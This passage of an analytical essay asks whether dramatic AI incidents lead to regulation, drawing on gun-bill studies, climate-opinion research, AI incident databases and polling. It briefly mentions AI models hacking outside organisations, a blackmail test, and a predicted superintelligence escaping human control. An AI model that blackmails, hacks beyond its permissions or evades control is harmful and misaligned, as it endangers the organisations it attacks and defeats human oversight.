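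It also helped that the government had very few companies to deal with. Vance reached the heads of the main developers in one call, and only three companies appear to have made the private cryptography disclosures. By contrast, a treaty on autonomous weapons needs the agreement of 128 states. But having so few decision-makers also makes action easier to block, and one call from Sacks was enough to stop the order in May. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which suggests that, because these arrangements are private, the public record understates how far technical findings have influenced what companies release.

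### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The magazine *Reason* described its terms that November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

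The main case for the bill is an expert argument about systems that do not yet exist. The bill's supporters can point to real incidents, such as the hacks that Anthropic disclosed in July, but no agency can test the prediction that a superintelligent system would escape human control. An official who doubts the argument has nothing to check that is comparable to a list of software flaws.

The lack of a checkable result is only one possible reason why the bill has not passed. It needs majorities in both chambers, it has had only about three months, and it would stop some of the most profitable work in the economy. The June order needed one signature and let companies decline. A better comparison is between different requests based on the same evidence. In May the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, cited Mythos's hacking abilities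 as a reason for international limits on AI development, according to mattsbiodefense. No such limits followed. Strong evidence of a specific danger seems to have led to a specific response, but it does not seem to have made a much more demanding proposal acceptable.

### Whether the findings were vivid to specialists

Someone who believes that policy needs vividness can reply that specialists picture the harm themselves. An analyst who reads that a model can break into a hospital's network may imagine the hospital. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a message that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote after a private briefing on the cryptography findings: "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." Prince also told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that the week's scare was only the start. Vance's remarks about small-town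 banks and water plants were vivid in Nisbett and Ross's sense, because these places are concrete and close to many voters.

The objection is partly right, but it can become impossible to disprove. If any finding that alarms an expert counts as vivid, then every finding that leads to action will count as vivid. To keep the claim testable, vividness has to describe how someone presents a finding, separate from how dangerous the finding is.

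The two explanations make different predictions. If evidence is enough, specialists should respond more to a stronger result, and its presentation should matter little. If vividness is necessary, a plain report of a serious danger should fail to move them until someone describes a victim or a disaster. Researchers could test this by giving security officials a strong or a weak result, with or without a description of a hospital losing power, and comparing their recommendations. Dated notes from the April briefings would also help by showing whether officials proposed action before anyone mentioned banks and water plants.

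The events of December allow a rough version of the first comparison. Anthropic's published attack on post-quantum encryption sounded frightening, and it came amid rumours that AI was about to break all encryption. But according to Johnson, the NSA announced no plan to abandon the one affected method it was adopting, because the attack was only theoretical. The private findings about systems in use led to an urgent warning. The agency seems to have judged both the attack and the findings by their practical danger.

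The public and investors had much less information than the NSA and reacted more broadly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and that an American official felt the need to say "People don't need to hoard food". The alarm spread through rumours about a danger that almost nobody could assess, and again no film or victim caused it.

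This supports the view that evidence alone was enough for the NSA on cryptography. The support is weaker for the June order, because Vance and Bessent are not computer scientists and somebody had to explain the findings to them. The public record shows that the explanation included hospitals and banks by the time Vance spoke to the companies, but not whether he would have made the call without them.

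## How often dramatic events change policy

The Cruise suspension, the Take It Down Act and the NSA's warning about encryption attracted attention partly because officials acted. Few people write about frightening incidents after which nothing changed, so well-known cases can show how an event led to a rule, but not how often this happens.

Studying only the accidents that were followed by new laws can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Out of 400 cities, 100 have a serious accident with a delivery robot. Within two years, 12 of those 100 pass a robot ordinance and 88 don't. Of the 300 cities without an accident, 24 also pass one. A researcher who studied only the 12 would find that every ordinance followed an accident. But 8% of cities acted without one, so about eight of the 12 would probably have acted anyway. The accidents therefore explain roughly four of the 36 ordinances.

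To estimate how often dramatic events change policy, researchers can start with the events, including the forgotten ones, and compare what followed with what happened in places or years without such an event. They have done this for disasters, mass shootings and extreme weather, but hardly at all for AI.

### Four kinds of disaster

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. All four can put a problem on the agenda. Lasting change depends heavily on who is ready to use the attention and on whether opponents can dispute the harm.

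After each large earthquake, a small, well-organised group of scientists and engineers could tell Congress what to study and how to make buildings safer. A permanent federal earthquake programme has existed since 1977. Hurricanes do enormous damage and make dramatic television, but no comparable group worked on them. After a hurricane, Congress mostly discussed how fast relief was arriving, and its interest faded as the repairs were finished. It did not create a similar programme for windstorms until 2004.

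Congress had argued about oil spill liability for some 14 years, with committed campaigners on one side and a powerful industry on the other, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Photographs showed birds and otters covered in oil. Nobody could deny the harm, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The nuclear industry and its critics were also well organised, but after Three Mile Island they could still argue about whether the accident had hurt anyone. The nuclear regulator tightened operator training and emergency planning under powers it already had, while the larger dispute continued.

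The hurricanes suggest that vividness is not enough to change policy, since a flattened town is at least as striking as an oiled beach. But the comparison is limited, because hurricanes come every year and people may accept them as normal, and because states sometimes act where Congress does not. Florida adopted a statewide building code after Hurricane Andrew, although it took ten years.

Sexual deepfakes resemble the oil spill because the harm was plain and a legal remedy was familiar. The blackmail test is more like Three Mile Island because Sacks and other critics could say that nothing bad had really happened.

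### Mass shootings and gun bills

The best count of dramatic events and laws is about guns. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers more than 20,000 firearm bills from all 50 state legislatures between 1989 and 2014, about 3,200 of which became law. It compares a state's legislation in the year after a mass shooting with its legislation in other years, and with legislation at the same time in states without a shooting. This accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The method works well here because legislators cannot choose when or where a shooting happens.

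A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by 15% over the following year. The average state considered about 16 such bills a year, so the increase amounts to two or three more bills. It was larger when the shooting received more press coverage.

Mass shootings cause well under 1% of American gun deaths. Luca and colleagues estimated that, per death, they had about 80 times as much effect on the number of bills as ordinary gun homicides. This is strong evidence that legislators respond to how people die as well as how many die. An AI failure that kills ten people at once may therefore lead to more bills than one that kills a hundred people in separate incidents, even if the second is easier to prevent.

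The results for enacted laws were very different. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws *loosening* gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Where Democrats were in control, the laws enacted did not change significantly. Overall, shootings did not significantly increase the number of laws tightening restrictions. States pass few gun laws in any one year, so a small effect could have gone undetected, but the evidence does not support the usual expectation that a mass shooting leads to stricter rules.

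Legislators in both parties were reacting to the same kind of event, but they already disagreed about the remedy. Many Republicans believed that armed citizens could stop an attacker, so a shooting strengthened their case for letting more people carry guns. Whether an AI disaster brings regulation, as some campaigners hope, could also depend on who is in power at the time. A serious cyberattack by a foreign AI system could persuade one legislature to require safety tests and another to remove rules that it thinks are slowing American companies down.

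The study ends in 2014, and gun politics has changed since. In 2018 Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle within weeks of the Parkland school shooting. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of gun control were now better organised and would be ready with specific policies whenever the issue made news. Their opponents had organised too, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing new restrictions. The study may also understate the effect of the most famous shootings, because they can prompt bills in the comparison states.

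### Living through extreme weather

Research on shootings examines how legislators respond to dramatic events, while research on extreme weather tests whether a frightening personal experience changes what the public wants. If people failed to act mainly because they had not seen or felt the danger, those who had lived through a flood or a fire should want more done about climate change.

Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, used a survey of the same Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014 to compare people whose county had a federally declared disaster with people whose county had none. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect on whether people thought climate change was real and needed action. Fires moved opinion by 0.08 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was gone a year later.

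Even the result for fires is fragile. Its confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.155, and it was the only significant result in eight tests, which covered four disasters at two points in time. If none of the disasters had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

Other research has found slightly larger effects, but they did not last. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016), in *Extreme weather events and climate change concern*, found a modest rise in concern after recent extreme weather and none after older events. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers put the limit at about three months. Support for specific measures may fade faster. *Extreme weather has limited effect on attitudes toward climate policies* (2017) reports that a later study Konisky worked on found a small increase in support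 for adapting to climate change, which had disappeared after a month. The drop in trust after the Tempe crash was similarly brief.

Whether studies find a link between unusual weather and climate opinion depends heavily on how they measure people's exposure to it. In a set of 73 papers published by early 2019, 27 of the 32 that asked people about their own experience found a link. Papers that used weather records to measure exposure had mixed results. People who already worry about climate change are more likely to notice unusual weather and blame climate change for it, so their opinions may affect the experiences they report. A poll showing that people who report being harmed by AI want more regulation would have the same problem.

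People's beliefs about the cause of an event may matter more than the event itself. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined survey answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. For five of the seven, exposure did not predict support for climate policies. Exposure to wildfires was associated with more support and exposure to heavy rain with less, but neither association held up in further checks. People who blamed climate change for their country's extreme weather were consistently more supportive.

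That study measured exposure by country, so it cannot show how people respond when their own house floods. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already support climate policy may be more likely to blame climate change for such events. But the result fits the earlier experiment, in which workers noticed an algorithm treating them badly but drew no conclusion about algorithms in government. An event seems to change people's views of policy only once they have an explanation for it.

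### Counting AI incidents

The same approach applied to AI would begin with a list of incidents, and two large ones exist. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on editors who check each submission. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI report, gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reported another 148 entries between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. Atherton's roundup for November to January had 108.

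The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that collects news stories in many languages and includes hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The monitor lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many. It found 435 in January 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these incidents led to a binding rule. The clearest candidates are the fake nudes in Aledo, the New Hampshire robocall, the Grok images and perhaps the Cruise crash. Even if 50 incidents worldwide had led to one, they would make up about 3% of the database's entries.

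The percentage would depend as much on which incidents the researcher calls dramatic as on what governments did. Most entries concern a single scam or an embarrassing chatbot answer and were never likely to lead to a law. If only one entry in 20 was dramatic, there would be about 81 dramatic incidents, and if ten of those led to a rule, the share would be 12%.

The database added nearly a quarter of its entries between November 2025 and July 2026, and few legislatures could have passed a law in response by now. A rule may also respond to a long series of similar incidents, as California's rules on blocked fire engines did, in which case it can't be attributed to any single entry.

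The lists are also a biased sample of AI failures. Booth (2026) in *TIME* describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, and Stanford HAI notes that it leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. An incident that leads to a law gets more coverage and so is more likely to be listed, which would make incidents look more influential than they are. Rising totals do not show that AI is becoming more dangerous per use, because far more people use it and more reporters write about it.

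There also seems to be no study that matches AI incidents to bills the way Luca and colleagues matched shootings. Such a study would be hard to do because a faulty chatbot reaches every state on the same day, whereas a shooting happens in one state and leaves others for comparison. Driverless cars and police software would be better subjects, since cities adopt them at different times.

The evidence on press coverage is also thin. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Coverage of a new incident competes with a growing number of stories about products, investment and jobs.

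### Public concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows their answers alongside the share who had used ChatGPT, also from Pew, and the number of entries in the AI Incident Database.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Had used ChatGPT | Recorded incidents |
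|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not yet released | Under 100 |
| 2022 | 38% | Released two weeks before the survey | About 100 |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% | About 150 |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% | 233 |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% | 362 |

Almost all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. In those eight months, ChatGPT became famous, OpenAI released GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed the pause letter and the statement on extinction, but there was no AI disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island. The surveys cannot separate these causes, and the letters would have received much less coverage if millions of people had not just tried a chatbot.

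Recorded incidents more than doubled over the next two years, but concern stayed level. The Cruise crash, the Biden robocall and the fake images of Taylor Swift all happened in that period. The incidents seem to have had no lasting effect on general concern, though a yearly survey could easily miss a reaction that lasted a month.

Using a chatbot had no obvious effect either. The share of Americans who had tried ChatGPT nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025, but concern about AI hardly changed. Using it may have reassured some people and worried others, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. Worldwide, optimism and nervousness about AI both rose in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so growing familiarity does not necessarily push opinion in one direction.

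The 2025 survey took place in June, before the Grok images and before Anthropic and OpenAI models hacked outside organisations. Those incidents were more serious than most earlier ones and could have had a larger effect on public opinion. But most people in Engagious's August 2026 focus groups had not heard of the OpenAI incident.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Party politics matters because, as in the gun study, an event may strengthen whatever each party already wanted. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that AI regulation, including some fairly strict kinds, initially had broad support in both parties. Only 129 legislative offices answered, about 2% of those invited, so the survey may overstate agreement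 if the people most interested in AI were also the most willing to compromise.

Jacobson and colleagues think the parties could agree because AI was not yet associated with either of them. Supporters of a bill could choose which existing policy area to attach it to, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". A bill on how insurers use algorithms, for example, did not have to become a fight about race and policing. Academics whom both parties trusted also helped.

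They identify four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who campaigns for those tools, and which policy area the bill ends up in. They say cooperation became harder after 2022, as lobbying became better coordinated, AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed, and legislators moved from setting up study groups to arguing about enforceable rules.

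A dramatic incident could affect all four. A wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition makes AI a policing issue, while a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot makes it a child protection issue, on which the parties agree more easily. The same weakness in AI testing could have led to both incidents.

Among the public, Republicans and Democrats disagree less about the danger of AI than about who should deal with it. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, whereas in 2021 Republicans were clearly more worried. But 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, a gap that may partly reflect who was president.

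AI policy has not yet followed the partisan pattern of gun policy. Jacobson and colleagues cite research finding that one party's control of state government did not seem to explain which states passed early AI laws, although individual legislators' party and ideology mattered increasingly. Some of the sharpest disagreements are also within parties, like the one among Trump's supporters over his June 2026 order. After a serious incident, a Republican government could therefore favor or oppose stricter regulation, depending on which faction the president listened to.
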